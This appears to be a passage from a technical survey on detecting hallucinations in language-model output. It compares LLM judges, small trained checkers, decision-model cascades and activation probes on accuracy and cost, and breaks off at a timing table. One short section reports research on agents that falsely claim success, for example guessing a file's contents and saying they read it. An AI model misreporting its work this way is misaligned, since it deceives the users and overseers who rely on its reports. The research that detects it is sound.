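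Suppose both models now judge the same 200 statements, one true and one false for each question. We assume that a model flags both statements when it is unsure of the answer, and that it accepts the false one and rejects the true one when it is confidently wrong. The small model catches 70 false statements and passes 40 true ones, for a balanced accuracy of 55%. The large model catches 90 and passes 80, for a balanced accuracy of 85%. The two models rank their own answers equally well, but the small one is a much worse judge because it answers half as many of the questions correctly.

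A stronger model's mistakes are also harder to detect. *Variation in Verification* (2025) had judges check solutions by models of different strengths. Weak models' solutions often contained contradictions, which made their errors easy to reject. Strong models made an early mistake, such as overlooking a case, and then reasoned consistently from it, so judges accepted more of their wrong solutions. A larger model may therefore be a better judge without getting better at checking its own answers, because its own errors are also harder to find.

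This also helps explain why Qwen3-8B was the best judge in Xiao and colleagues' tests but did little better than guessing in HaluCheck. Xiao and colleagues used paragraph-long answers by small models, whereas in HaluCheck the judge had to notice a wrong name or date in an otherwise accurate text.

### Size or training?

Parameter counts explain only part of the difference between judges. On English text in HaluCheck, Llama's score rose by about 9 points from 8 to 70 billion parameters, and Qwen3's rose by 8 from 8 to 235 billion. But Qwen3-235B scored slightly lower than Llama-3.3-70B, which has less than a third as many parameters. Gemini 3 Flash, the lighter of the two Gemini models, beat GPT-5.4 by 10 points.

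Some of these gaps may come from the settings. Qiu and colleagues used medium reasoning effort for the closed models that can reason, whereas the two Llama models don't have a reasoning mode. The gap between Llama and Gemini therefore reflects differences in training and reasoning as well as size, and Google hasn't published Gemini's size.

Judges of similar size also differ in how well they detect hallucinations. *FlashAttention with Statistics* (2026) compared nine judges with roughly 4 to 9 billion parameters, giving each the source text, question and answer. Qwen3.5-9B was the best on every dataset. The older GLM-4-9B is the same size, so Qwen3.5-9B's advantage over it must come from something other than size, probably better training.

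Training can also damage a judge's scores without changing its size. Kadavath and colleagues found that models trained with human feedback to be helpful and harmless gave badly calibrated probabilities. Flattening these with a temperature of 2.5 largely fixed the problem, so the probabilities still held information about which answers were correct. Training a model to reason doesn't guarantee better self-checks. In *One Axis, No Brake*, two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning had AUROCs of 0.64 and 0.72 on science questions, compared with 0.79 for OLMo-2-7B, an ordinary instruction-tuned model.

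### What different deployments require

An operator with limited computing power may want a small model to answer questions and withhold its least reliable answers. A model with 3 to 9 billion parameters may be enough, because it only has to rank its answers by reliability, but the answers it keeps will still be worse than a large model's. For example, GPT-4.1 and Ministral-3-3B had similar AUROCs on the medical questions. If each kept half of its right answers and 30% of its wrong ones, which is plausible at those AUROCs, about 55% of the answers GPT-4.1 kept would be right, compared with 30% of Ministral's.

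A judge has the hardest task when it checks a strong model's facts from memory, because it has to be right about facts that the target gets wrong. The strongest affordable judge is therefore the natural choice, and an operator who upgrades the target should test the judge again. Even Gemini 3.1 Pro gave a wrong verdict on about 7% of the English texts in HaluCheck and no verdict on another 17%.

Judging mathematics may be less demanding. In *Hard2Verify* (2025), three leading models checked each step of their own solutions to very hard problems. They consistently judged a larger share of the steps correctly than they had written correctly, which the paper suggests may mean that a judge need not be as strong as the model it checks. But this is a low bar, because a judge that accepted every step would have equal shares, and even a slight ability to spot errors would put it ahead.

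If the operator can supply a reliable source, the judge needs less knowledge, so a smaller model is more likely to be enough. Sometimes a program can do the check instead. For example, it can catch an invented import, the kind of error that most judges in *DELULU* found hardest, by looking it up in a list of the library's modules. Agent records are an exception, because even the strongest models in HaluCheck often failed to use the evidence already in the record.

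Some operators need a confidence figure they can read as a probability, for instance to decide which cases a person should review. *When Can We Trust LLM Graders?* (2026) tested models that marked students' answers and stated their confidence. The average calibration error was 0.197 for the small models and 0.142 for the large ones. Scale improved marking accuracy more than calibration, so a larger judge's confidence figures still need checking against labelled examples.

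## Can a small model trained for the task replace a large judge?

If an operator has a source for every answer, the judge only has to decide whether the source supports the answer. Researchers have trained small models, often called checkers, to do only this. A checker reads a document and a claim and returns a score. In 2024 the best checkers nearly matched GPT-4 at a tiny fraction of its cost. Large models have since moved ahead on difficult cases. Decision models, a newer kind of commercial model, offer similar savings on a wider range of errors.

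### How is a small checker trained?

Vectara, a company that sells question-answering software, released an early checker called HHEM in late 2023. According to its model card, *hallucination evaluation model*, HHEM started as DeBERTa, a small model that reads text but doesn't generate it. Vectara trained it first on pairs of sentences labelled for whether the first implies the second, then on three datasets labelled for factual consistency. HHEM scores a claim against a source, and a score below 0.5 counts as a likely hallucination. If the source describes a person on a horse jumping over a broken-down airplane, the claim that the person is outdoors on a horse scores 0.996, and the claim that the person is ordering an omelette at a diner scores 0.0005.

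Real answers are harder to check than such pairs, because one sentence can contain several facts and the evidence for each can be spread over several sentences. Human labels for these cases are scarce, so the researchers behind *MiniCheck* (2024) had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 produce training examples. One of their two methods starts with a claim:

1. GPT-3.5 splits the claim into separate facts, for example that a bridge opened in 1932 and that an Italian engineer designed it.
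2. For each fact, GPT-4 writes two sentences that support it only in combination, such as "The bridge opened in the same year as the airport" and "The airport opened in 1932".
3. GPT-4 writes a document that includes all these sentences. This document supports the claim.
4. GPT-4 writes another document that leaves out one sentence, such as the one with the airport's opening date. If nothing else implies the bridge's opening year, this document does not support the claim.
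5. The researchers also pair the documents with shorter claims. The second document still supports a claim about the engineer, but not one about the opening year.

The resulting examples are very similar but have opposite labels, so a model can't learn to accept every claim on the same topic as the document. The other method starts with real documents. GPT-4 summarises a passage in one sentence, and the researchers delete the passage's sentences one at a time to see which facts in the summary are no longer supported.

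The two methods produced 14,000 examples. The researchers added 21,000 existing sentence pairs that earlier models had got wrong, and trained a version of Flan-T5 with 770 million parameters. Its balanced accuracy across ten datasets averaged 74.7%, against 75.3% for GPT-4. Checking about 13,000 claims cost $0.24 with the small model and $107 with GPT-4. The same Flan-T5 scored only 61.4% when trained on 163,000 ordinary sentence pairs, so the choice of training examples mattered more than their number.

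In *HHEM 2.1*, Vectara also reported that a later version of its checker had higher F1 scores than prompted GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The checker took 0.6 seconds to judge a long text on a consumer graphics card, while a more elaborate method using GPT-4 took up to 35 seconds.

### How do checkers compare with newer judges?

A later comparison, mostly by researchers who worked at Vectara, was less favourable to HHEM. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (Tamber, Bao and colleagues, 2025) tested checkers and prompted general models on four sets of summaries. The table gives their balanced accuracy, with the same prompt used for all the general models. The last column covers FaithBench, a set of difficult summaries written by ten more recent models.

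| Detector | Parameters | Average of four datasets | FaithBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| HHEM-2.1-Open | 0.11 billion | 65.8% | 52.6% |
| MiniCheck, larger version | 7 billion | 73.5% | 55.7% |
| Llama 3.1, prompted | 8 billion | 58.2% | 51.3% |
| Qwen2.5, prompted | 7 billion | 65.7% | 53.4% |
| Qwen2.5, prompted | 72 billion | 75.3% | 58.3% |
| GPT-4o, prompted | Not published | 77.4% | 62.5% |
| o3-mini, prompted | Not published | 76.2% | 63.3% |

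Training helps at a given size. HHEM matched a prompted model more than 60 times as large, and MiniCheck beat prompted models of about its own size by 8 to 15 points. But the largest prompted models were still better. Every detector in the table did poorly on FaithBench, partly because FaithBench uses articles on which detectors disagreed. HHEM and GPT-4o were among those detectors, which may have lowered their scores.

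A small trained model can nearly match a large judge on short claims. In *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* (2025), the original small MiniCheck had a macro F1 of 0.827 on about 3,000 claims from biographies, compared with 0.840 for GPT-4o.

A checker that gives a whole text one score works less well on long texts. *Hallucination Detection and Evaluation of Large Language Model* (Zhang, Wang and Meng, 2025) found that HHEM caught 67% of hallucinated answers to questions but only 32% of hallucinated summaries. Most sentences in a bad summary are correct, which keeps the overall score high. Checking the summary in parts raised the share caught to about 54%, but it also raised the false positive rate from 21% to 31%. Dividing the text further doesn't always help. Splitting sentences into single facts lowered the balanced accuracy of the best MiniCheck model from 74.7% to 73.3% and required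 two to four times as many checks.

Small checkers also have trouble when a claim requires several steps of reasoning. *Verifying the Verifiers* (Seo, Han and colleagues, 2025) compared the 7-billion-parameter MiniCheck with large models that had nine worked examples in their prompts. On fairly ordinary claims, MiniCheck's macro F1 was 82.0, close to the 85.4 of OpenAI's o1. MiniCheck fell further behind o1 on CoverBench, which includes financial tables and other complex formats (59.3 against 75.1), and on HoVer, where a claim depends on facts from several articles (74.9 against 85.3).

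Label errors can hide such gaps. Seo and colleagues collected 1,749 examples and found that 117 had wrong labels and 159 were ambiguous. After they corrected the wrong labels and removed the ambiguous examples, MiniCheck fell from second to fifth among the models they ranked. However, they rechecked only examples where a large model disagreed with the label, so the changes probably favoured large models somewhat.

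Better training may have closed the gap again. In *FaithLens*, Si, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter checker on verdicts and explanations written by a DeepSeek reasoning model. They kept an example only if the verdict matched the original label and the explanation made the correct label more probable. They then used reinforcement learning to reward the checker for correct verdicts and for explanations that led an ordinary Llama model to the correct verdict. FaithLens outperformed GPT-5.2 and o3 on a set of 12 tasks. Eleven of these come from the collection introduced with MiniCheck, so the result is weaker evidence of how the checker performs on other material.

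### Decision models

A decision model chooses among fixed labels and gives a probability for each, without an explanation. Unlike MiniCheck, which only compares claims with documents, it can apply any criteria the operator supplies. In *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection*, Liu, Xue and colleagues compared five decision models with gpt-6-sol, a general model from OpenAI, on 9,852 items covering five types of error. They asked gpt-6-sol for only a verdict and probabilities, the same output the decision models give.

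The decision models were jev from TypeSafe AI, d1 from Liquid AI, clef from Cloudflare, pplx from Perplexity and gpt-6-luna from OpenAI. They are cheap but not necessarily small. Clef and pplx have 27 billion parameters each, and the other sizes aren't public. The table gives balanced accuracy for each type of error, and average cost and response time across all items.

| Judge | Factual contradictions | Fabricated facts | Conflicts with a source | Contradictions within a response | Broken instructions | Cost per 1,000 items | Response time |
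|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| jev | 75.0% | 80.7% | 82.5% | 69.0% | 61.8% | $0.055 | 0.27 s |
| d1 | 67.8% | 70.5% | 75.8% | 58.5% | 62.5% | $0.041 | 0.33 s |
| clef | 72.1% | 71.2% | 68.2% | 61.3% | 64.5% | $0.263 | 0.51 s |
| pplx | 78.9% | 79.9% | 82.7% | 73.3% | 71.1% | $0.021 | 0.31 s |
| gpt-6-luna | 77.8% | 82.7% | 64.0% | 67.0% | 54.2% | $0.105 | 0.26 s |
| gpt-6-sol | 81.6% | 82.0% | 82.7% | 77.1% | 78.9% | $3.13 | 2.10 s |

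The best decision model matched gpt-6-sol on fabricated facts and conflicts with a source, and came within 3 points on factual contradictions. It was about 4 points behind on contradictions within a response and 8 on failures to follow instructions. Detecting the last two types often requires comparing distant parts of a text or checking a list of requirements one by one.

Pplx costs about $0.02 per 1,000 items and gpt-6-sol about $3, or nearly 150 times as much. Most of the difference comes from the price of input text, which is $0.02 per million tokens for pplx and $2 for gpt-6-sol. These are list prices, so they don't show how much computing each model needs. MiniCheck cost about $0.018 per 1,000 claims in 2024, so a specialised checker is no longer much cheaper than every commercial alternative. However, an operator can run a specialised checker without sending data to another company.

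### Equal scores, opposite errors

The judges tied on conflicts with a source but made very different errors. Pplx missed 31.5% of the hallucinated answers and wrongly flagged 3.2% of the others. Gpt-6-sol missed 5.9% but wrongly flagged 28.8%. Jev missed 20.6% and wrongly flagged 14.4%.

At these rates, if 50 of 1,000 answers conflicted with their source, pplx would catch 34 of them and wrongly flag 30 correct answers, so about half of its flags would be right. Gpt-6-sol would catch 47 but wrongly flag 274, so only about 15% of its flags would be right. Pplx would suit an operator with few reviewers, while gpt-6-sol would suit one for whom a missed error would have serious consequences. These figures assume the usual threshold of 0.5, which an operator can change.

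The average also doesn't show which answers are hard to judge. In the source-conflict test, Liu and colleagues found that pplx caught 96% of answers with at least three unsupported passages but only 57% of those with one. Gpt-6-sol caught 91% of answers with one unsupported passage. Accuracy also depended on which model wrote the answer. On answers by versions of Llama 2, pplx had a balanced accuracy of 85% and gpt-6-sol 78%. On answers by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, pplx fell to 54%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, while gpt-6-sol scored 80%. The 54% may be based on relatively few hallucinated answers, but it suggests that the tie between the two judges' averages depends on including answers from weaker models.

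The judges were much better at detecting factual errors that had been inserted on purpose than errors that models made naturally. On fabricated facts, pplx scored 94.8% on a dataset of errors inserted by GPT-4o, but only 63.8% on a dataset of errors that ChatGPT and Llama models made themselves. Gpt-6-sol, a large judge, also dropped, from 92.6% to 68.4%.

### Cascades of decision models

A decision model's probabilities can show which items to send to another model. Liu and colleagues tested cascades of three decision models, ordered from most to least accurate on each type of error. The first model judges every item and passes on those where its confidence is lowest. The second does the same with the items it receives, and the third decides the rest. For conflicts with a source, the best version had pplx judge everything and pass the least certain 20% to jev, which made the final decision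 on them.

The operator has to choose what share of items each model passes on. Liu and colleagues tried 36 combinations and reported the best one for each type of error. Choosing settings on the same items used for testing makes the results look better than they would on new items, so Liu and colleagues also divided the items into five parts, chose the settings on four and tested them on the fifth, repeating this for each part. The table gives balanced accuracy.

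| Type of error | Best single decision model | Cascade, best settings | Cascade, cross-checked | gpt-6-sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual contradictions | 78.9% | 82.2% | 81.7% | 81.6% |
| Fabricated facts | 82.7% | 84.6% | 84.4% | 82.0% |
| Conflicts with a source | 82.7% | 84.6% | 84.2% | 82.7% |
| Contradictions within a response | 73.3% | 73.3% | 73.3% | 77.1% |
| Broken instructions | 71.1% | 71.8% | 71.4% | 78.9% |

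With the best settings, the cascade matched or beat gpt-6-sol on the first three types at 1% to 3% of its cost. After cross-checking, it still led by 0.1, 2.3 and 1.6 points, but none of these differences was statistically significant. The cascade remained significantly better than the best single decision model on all three types. Even the cross-checked figures may be slightly too high, because the researchers used all the items to choose and order the models.

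The cascade didn't help with contradictions within a response, where the best settings never used a second model. The decision models shared more of their errors on these, so the second model often repeated the first one's mistake. A majority vote of the three models did worse than the cascade on every type, since two weaker models could outvote the best one.

A cascade can also end with a large judge, which costs more but can help where decision models are weak. Li, Miao and colleagues (2026) tested jev on a wider range of judging tasks in *JEV-as-a-Judge*. It came within three points of GPT-6 when the verdict was evident from the text, but fell behind on mathematics, code and logic. They then had jev pass its uncertain cases to a reasoning judge, using a threshold fixed in advance. On 1,610 new pairs, this cascade was 0.9 points more accurate than GPT-6 alone, at 41% of the cost. It also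 matched GPT-6's accuracy in a live test on two new workloads. These results are better evidence for cascades than results with settings chosen on the test items.

### Training a model to check its own solutions

A general model can also learn to judge better without losing its other abilities. Chen and colleagues, whose Qwen2.5 models became better judges of mathematics after practising on their own solutions, used a procedure that needs no human labels beyond a reference answer for each problem:

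1. The model writes eight solutions to each problem.
2. A program compares the final answers with the reference and labels each solution right or wrong.
3. The researchers discard unusable solutions, and problems that the model never solves. They then select equal numbers of right and wrong solutions from many different problems.
4. The model judges the selected solutions, and reinforcement learning rewards it for right verdicts.

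The model keeps producing new solutions during training, so it trains on the mistakes it currently makes, which inserted errors may not resemble.

Training improved the models' accuracy at judging another model's solutions by 5 to 17 points, and it also made their verdicts on their own solutions more useful. Chen and colleagues had the smallest model solve each problem several times, then chose the final answer by majority vote, with or without the model's verdicts on its solutions. Adding the verdicts raised the score on one set of competition problems from 25.8% to 27.2% when the model had been trained to judge, but lowered it slightly, from 22.4% to 22.3%, when it had not. The largest model, once trained to judge, also solved problems with about a quarter as many tokens as a version trained only to solve them, with almost the same average accuracy (38.4% against 38.9%).

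### Do the gains carry over?

A trained judge can usually handle answers from a new model if the subject and the type of error stay similar. Chen and colleagues' models learned from their own mathematics solutions and got better at judging another model's. Xiao and colleagues' 8-billion-parameter judge also worked on answers from models outside its training data, though its calibration got worse on a new dataset.

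Small trained models are less accurate on new subjects. *FISCAL* (2025) tested the 7-billion-parameter MiniCheck on two financial datasets, and it judged only 69.2% and 58.6% of claims correctly. Further training on financial examples raised these figures only to 75.6% and 62.6%.

A small model can learn to catch a new type of error without losing other skills. Seo and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter checker on ordinary sentence pairs, then trained another version with 25,200 additional claims that required combining facts from several documents. Macro F1 rose from 58.5 to 66.0 on CoverBench and from 75.6 to 81.0 on HoVer, and scores on simpler claims rose slightly. The additional claims came from Wikipedia, so the skill carried over to at least some other material, including CoverBench's tables. However, o1 scored higher on both tests.

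Training can also teach a model patterns specific to one benchmark, as the fine-tuning on HaluCheck described earlier seems to have done. There is little evidence that training a model to judge mathematics improves its judgments of facts, and Chen and colleagues leave this question open.

An operator therefore has to test a small judge on the actual task, which can require many labelled answers. If 5% of answers are hallucinated, 1,000 labelled answers contain only about 50 hallucinations, so a measured catch rate of 70% would have a margin of error of about 13 points either way. That is too wide to distinguish pplx from jev on conflicts with a source.

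## How do black-box checks compare with reading a model's internal states, in accuracy, money and time?

Even a small judge has to process the whole answer again before giving a verdict. A probe avoids this by using activations the target model already computed while writing the answer. The probe adds almost no computing, but the operator needs the model's weights and, for most probes, a set of labelled answers.

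### How does a linear probe work?

For each token, every layer of a typical model with 8 billion parameters produces a list of 4,096 activations. A linear probe multiplies each number in one of these lists by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability that the answer is hallucinated:

p = σ(w · h + b), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Here h is the list of activations, w is the list of weights and b is a constant. Suppose a layer had only two activations, 2 and −1, and the probe had weights of 0.8 and 0.5 and a constant of −0.4. The total would be 1.6 − 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.7, which gives a probability of 0.67.

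To train a probe, researchers run labelled answers through the model and save the activations from one layer. They then adjust w and b until the probe gives high probabilities to hallucinated answers and low ones to correct answers. The model doesn't change. SAPLMA, an early detector of this kind that Azaria and Mitchell introduced in 2023, trains a classifier on a model's activations to predict whether a statement is true.

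A probe with thousands of weights can memorise its training examples instead of learning a general pattern. Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski (2026), in *Grounding Probes*, reduced this problem by compressing each list of activations to 512 numbers before training. The gap in AUROC between training data and new data was 0.087 to 0.202 without compression and about 0.01 with it.

### Training without knowing which answers are true

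In *Semantic Entropy Probes*, Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024) trained a probe without truth labels. They sampled ten answers to each training question, computed the semantic entropy, and marked it high or low. The probe learned to predict this mark from the activations for a single answer, so an operator pays for repeated sampling only during training.

The probes predicted the mark with AUROCs between 0.7 and 0.95, depending on the model and dataset. When the researchers gave Llama-2-7B a passage containing the answer alongside each trivia question, the model's accuracy rose from 26% to 78% and its semantic entropy fell from 1.84 to 0.50. The probe's predictions fell too, although its training data had no such passages.

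On datasets like those in their training data, these probes detected wrong answers about as well as probes trained on truth labels. On new datasets, their AUROC was 0.02 to 0.11 higher, depending on the model. Kossen and colleagues suggest that a probe trained on truth labels may learn which subjects a model is bad at in one dataset, which doesn't help on another.

The probes still performed worse than sampling ten answers to each new question. They probably also share sampling's main weakness, since a probe that predicts entropy well will assign a low risk to an error that the model repeats in every sample.

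### Flagging invented names as the model writes them

One score for a long answer doesn't show which part is wrong. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) trained probes that score every token. To label the training answers, Claude Sonnet 4 searched the web and marked names, dates, citations and similar details as supported or not.

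A label can cover more text than the error itself. For example, only the final digits may be wrong in "born in 2002". Training therefore gradually shifts focus from every token in a phrase to the highest-scoring token. It rewards the probe when at least one token in an invented detail scores high and every token in a correct detail scores low.

The researchers tested an ordinary linear probe and a version that also trains adapters, which are small sets of weights added to the model. The table gives AUROCs for Llama-3.3-70B. The last column shows how many hallucinations the version with adapters caught when it wrongly flagged 10% of correct items.

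| Test | Perplexity | Semantic entropy | Linear probe | Probe with adapters | Caught at 10% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long factual answers | 0.706 | 0.714 | 0.867 | 0.905 | 72% |
| Long medical answers | 0.645 | 0.604 | 0.873 | 0.906 | 71% |
| TriviaQA | 0.812 | 0.810 | 0.948 | 0.983 | 95% |
| Mathematics problems | 0.780 | 0.793 | 0.864 | 0.875 | 65% |

The probes had their largest lead on long answers, where self-checks were also less accurate. When Obeso and colleagues asked two Llama models whether individual sentences in their own answers contained a hallucination, the AUROCs were 0.81 to 0.89 for trivia but only 0.58 to 0.68 for long answers. Training the models to answer this question helped only slightly.

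Some of the probes' lead may come from the labels. In a test with errors inserted on purpose, Claude's labelling caught 81% of the errors and wrongly flagged 16% of the unchanged details. The probes were trained and tested on labels of this kind, so reproducing Claude's mistakes could raise their scores. Perplexity and semantic entropy are not trained on labels, so they could not gain in this way. The trivia test was also relatively easy, because it included only questions that the model got right in all five attempts or wrong in all five.

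A linear probe without adapters leaves the model's output unchanged, but adapters can change what the model writes. When the adapters were unrestricted, Llama-3.1-8B won only 36% of comparisons with the original model, as judged by GPT-4.1. A penalty for departing from the original model's probabilities raised this to 53% and lowered the probe's AUROC from 0.894 to 0.890.

These probes look for invented details, so they may miss a false statement that connects real people, places or dates. For example, a model may wrongly write that a real senator opposed a real treaty.

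### Sixteen detectors on the same answers

Researchers usually test their own detector on models and datasets they chose. *OpenHalDet* compares 16 detectors on the same answers, with the same labels, across 17 datasets. Li and colleagues tested four models on all 17 datasets and a fifth, Llama-3.3-70B, on seven. The table gives average AUROCs for question answering. The SelfCheckGPT row is for the version that uses a small entailment classifier.

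| Detector | Access | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verbalised confidence | Black-box | 0.685 | 0.630 | 0.619 | 0.644 |
| SelfCheckGPT | Black-box | 0.737 | 0.698 | 0.626 | 0.629 |
| Perplexity | Grey-box | 0.760 | 0.712 | 0.666 | 0.672 |
| P(True) | Grey-box | 0.716 | 0.685 | 0.769 | 0.739 |
| Semantic entropy | Grey-box | 0.625 | 0.660 | 0.590 | 0.587 |
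| SAPLMA | White-box | 0.810 | 0.760 | 0.809 | 0.740 |
| Semantic entropy probe | White-box | 0.810 | 0.658 | 0.648 | 0.729 |
| PRISM | White-box | 0.820 | 0.741 | 0.737 | 0.710 |
| MIND | White-box | 0.775 | 0.784 | 0.754 | 0.783 |
| CCS | White-box | 0.555 | 0.538 | 0.582 | 0.617 |

PRISM uses a prompt to shape the activations before it trains a classifier on them. MIND trains without human labels on activations from text generation, and CCS looks for a consistent direction in pairs of contrasting activations.

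On Llama-3.1-8B, the best probes had AUROCs of 0.81 to 0.82, well above SelfCheckGPT and P(True). But the eight white-box methods averaged 0.700, almost the same as the black-box average of 0.702, because four of them scored between 0.55 and 0.62 and pulled down the average. Access to activations therefore helps only with a good method for using them, though the average matters little to an operator who can choose one good detector.

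The advantage of the best probes also varied by model and task. On Qwen3-14B, SAPLMA and P(True) tied on question answering. When Llama-3.1-8B had to call software tools, SAPLMA scored 0.932, perplexity 0.832 and the best text-only method 0.788. On summaries, no method scored above 0.70 for any of the four models. On multilingual questions, a version of SelfCheckGPT that measures text similarity beat every white-box method for the two Llama models, but MIND beat it by at least 0.17 for the two Qwen models. On Llama-3.3-70B, the best white-box method beat the best other method on all seven datasets, by margins ranging from less than 0.001 to 0.132.

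The comparison favours probes that learn from labels, because they train on one part of each dataset and are tested on another. An operator's questions may differ more from the training data. The benchmark also used five samples per question instead of the usual ten, which may have hurt the sampling methods. This might help explain why the semantic entropy probe unexpectedly beat semantic entropy itself by 0.185 on Llama-3.1-8B. The probe may smooth out some of the noise in five-sample scores, or the benchmark's version may differ from the original.

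### Are probes better than an outside judge?

*OpenHalDet* can't answer this question, because none of its 16 detectors uses a different, stronger language model to judge the answer. Two studies from October 2026 provide some evidence.

Rathmayr and colleagues compared reading a model's activations with asking the same model for a verdict. They gave this model, the observer, a source text, a question and another model's answer. In one version, a probe predicted hallucinations from the observer's activations for the answer. In the other, they asked the observer whether the source failed to support any part of the answer, and used the probability of "Yes". The answer could come from any model, including a closed one, because the observer needed only text.

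| Observer | Asked for a verdict | Read by a probe |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.661 | 0.879 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.728 | 0.894 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.418 | 0.888 |

The AUROCs suggest that the observers' activations contained much more information about unsupported text than their verdicts did, though the probes had learned from 15,090 labelled answers in the same benchmark and the prompted observers had seen no examples. LettuceDetect, a text classifier trained on the same labelled answers, scored 0.864, only 0.015 to 0.030 below the probes. Averaging its scores with the best probe's gave 0.924, which suggests that the two make partly different mistakes.

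The observers had at most 14 billion parameters, so the test gives little evidence of how a probe compares with a leading commercial judge. *MCAIR* (Xu, Song and colleagues, 2026) used stronger judges, GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3.2. The task was to detect agents that report success after failing to do what the user asked. For example, an agent can't open a file, guesses its contents and reports that it has read the file. Across three open models with 8 to 14 billion parameters, the probe beat the stronger of the two judges by an average of 0.086 in AUROC.

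This result may not apply to judging in general, for two reasons. First, DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-4o-mini are well behind the best current judges. Second, all the false reports came from tasks that the researchers had set up to fail, while many of the honest reports came from separate tasks that an agent could complete. A trained probe could therefore raise its score by recognising the kind of task.

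It's also unclear how much activations add to signals an operator can get without them. *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) added activations to a detector that already combined several output signals. On multiple-choice questions, the AUROC rose by 0.029 for a Qwen model and 0.060 for a Llama model. On a second task, checking whether identifiers existed in a database, the gains were 0.004 or less because the output signals already worked almost perfectly.

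*Detection Without Correction* (2026) found that confidence scores based on a model's output beat probes for every model above 410 million parameters, and concluded that the main advantage of probes is that they can warn earlier. *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) found that a probe did better for Qwen2.5-3B on reasoning problems, with an AUROC of 0.953, compared with 0.823 for agreement among five samples, 0.721 for P(True) and 0.674 for verbalised confidence. But the AUROC of that paper's probes varied widely between models, from 0.669 for one with 7 billion parameters to 0.977 for one with 72 billion.

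Probes may be most useful for answers that look safe by other measures. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) tested three models with 8 to 9 billion parameters on financial calculations. The probe helped most on confident answers, where output signals carried little information. An operator could therefore use token probabilities to find doubtful answers and a probe to check the rest.

### Which detector suits which kind of error?

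Tong, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *When the Wrong Key Wins*, argue that detectors rank differently on different benchmarks because the benchmarks contain different kinds of errors. They distinguish four kinds:

| Kind of error | What goes wrong | Best-suited detectors |
|---|---|---|
| Missing knowledge | The model hasn't learned the fact, so its answer is a guess | Sampling or probes, or a source if one is available |
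| Wrong knowledge | The model has learned something false and may repeat it confidently | Comparison with a source |
| Distraction | The model knows the fact, but something in the question leads it to a different answer | Removing words from the question |
| Unstable reasoning | Small changes in the working lead to different answers | Sampling or probes |

In one example of distraction, a model has to choose whether Eric Clapton or Rod Stewart recorded for Warner Bros. Records but was not associated with a group called the All-Stars. The answer is Stewart, because Clapton was associated with the group. The model chooses Clapton, probably because its training data links him more strongly to the record label.

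Tong and colleagues detect such errors by removing the keyword that most affects the model's choice, then measuring how the remaining keywords affect that choice. When the original answer was wrong, removing a misleading keyword often leads the model to choose the right one, whereas removing the key evidence for a right answer tends to leave no answer clearly favoured. A classifier trained on labelled answers converts these changes into a risk score. The method needs access to the model's internals and must run the model many times per question.

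On questions about scientists where Llama-3.1-8B demonstrably knew the relevant facts, 57% of the errors were distractions. Removing keywords had an AUROC of 0.910, compared with 0.730 for the best method using activations and 0.593 for SelfCheckGPT. MiniCheck, the small checker, reached 0.926 when given profiles of the scientists. On school mathematics problems, removing keywords reached 0.747, below SelfCheckGPT at 0.790 and the best method using activations at 0.806.

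The theory doesn't explain all the results. On TriviaQA, only 11% of the errors were distractions and 48% were wrong knowledge, which should favour MiniCheck, yet removing keywords scored 0.949 and MiniCheck 0.823. The researchers' tests for sorting errors also require the right answer, so an operator can't use them to choose the best detector for each new answer. But an operator can sort a labelled sample of errors and then choose detectors for the most common kinds.

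### How much does it cost to check one answer?

For an eight-sentence answer, a direct judge needs one call. If it uses ten samples, the prompted version of SelfCheckGPT needs ten more answers from the target model and 80 judgments, one for each pair of sentence and sample. Comparing the target's ten samples with ten from a second model requires generating the second model's answers as well, and making 100 comparisons.

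To estimate the cost from these counts, suppose the question has 50 tokens, each sentence has 25, and each judgment needs 50 tokens of instructions. Suppose every model costs $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens. A small classifier makes the 100 comparisons on the operator's own computer at negligible cost.

| Check | Tokens read | Tokens written | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
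| Direct judge, verdict only | 300 | 1 | $0.0006 |
| Direct judge that writes 500 tokens of reasoning | 300 | 501 | $0.0056 |
| Ten samples from the target, compared by a small classifier | 500 | 2,000 | $0.021 |
| The same, plus ten samples from a second model | 1,000 | 4,000 | $0.042 |
| Prompted SelfCheckGPT | 22,500 | 2,080 | $0.066 |

Prompted SelfCheckGPT costs about 100 times as much as a direct verdict, mainly because the judge rereads each sample for each of the eight sentences. Judging all eight sentences in one call would avoid most of this, but might affect accuracy. In this example, adding reasoning to a direct verdict multiplies its cost by about nine, which is still much less than the cost of sampling.

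Real judgments can cost more because the inputs are longer. In *HalluJudge* (2026), which checked comments on computer code, direct judgments cost an average of $4 per 1,000 comments with GPT-5.1 and $9 with Gemini 3. Prompting the model to explore several lines of reasoning gave the best results but added $5 to $7 per 1,000. Decision models are far cheaper, at 2 to 26 cents per 1,000 items in *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection*.

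Sampling can also cost less. *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (2025) estimates semantic entropy with a Bayesian method that needs 41% fewer samples for the same performance. If the same reduction applied here, an operator would need about six samples instead of ten.

For an operator who runs the models, a count of operations is more useful than a price list. A model performs roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter for each token, so a model with 8 billion parameters needs about 16 billion operations per token. A probe on 4,096 activations needs about 8,000 to score one token, or roughly one two-millionth as many. Scoring all 200 tokens of the answer adds only 1.6 million operations to the roughly 4 trillion that the model needs to read the question and write the answer.

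This saving applies only when the probe uses the target's own activations. The observer in Rathmayr and colleagues' method has to read the source, question and answer first, so it needs about as much computing as a judge of the same size that gives a one-word verdict.

### What did the detectors take in practice?

Li and colleagues timed the detectors on answers by Llama-3.2-3B, using one high-end graphics card. The table gives averages over four datasets, with up to 100 answers from each.

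| Check | Extra tokens written per answer | Seconds for up to 100 answers |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0 | 4.5 |
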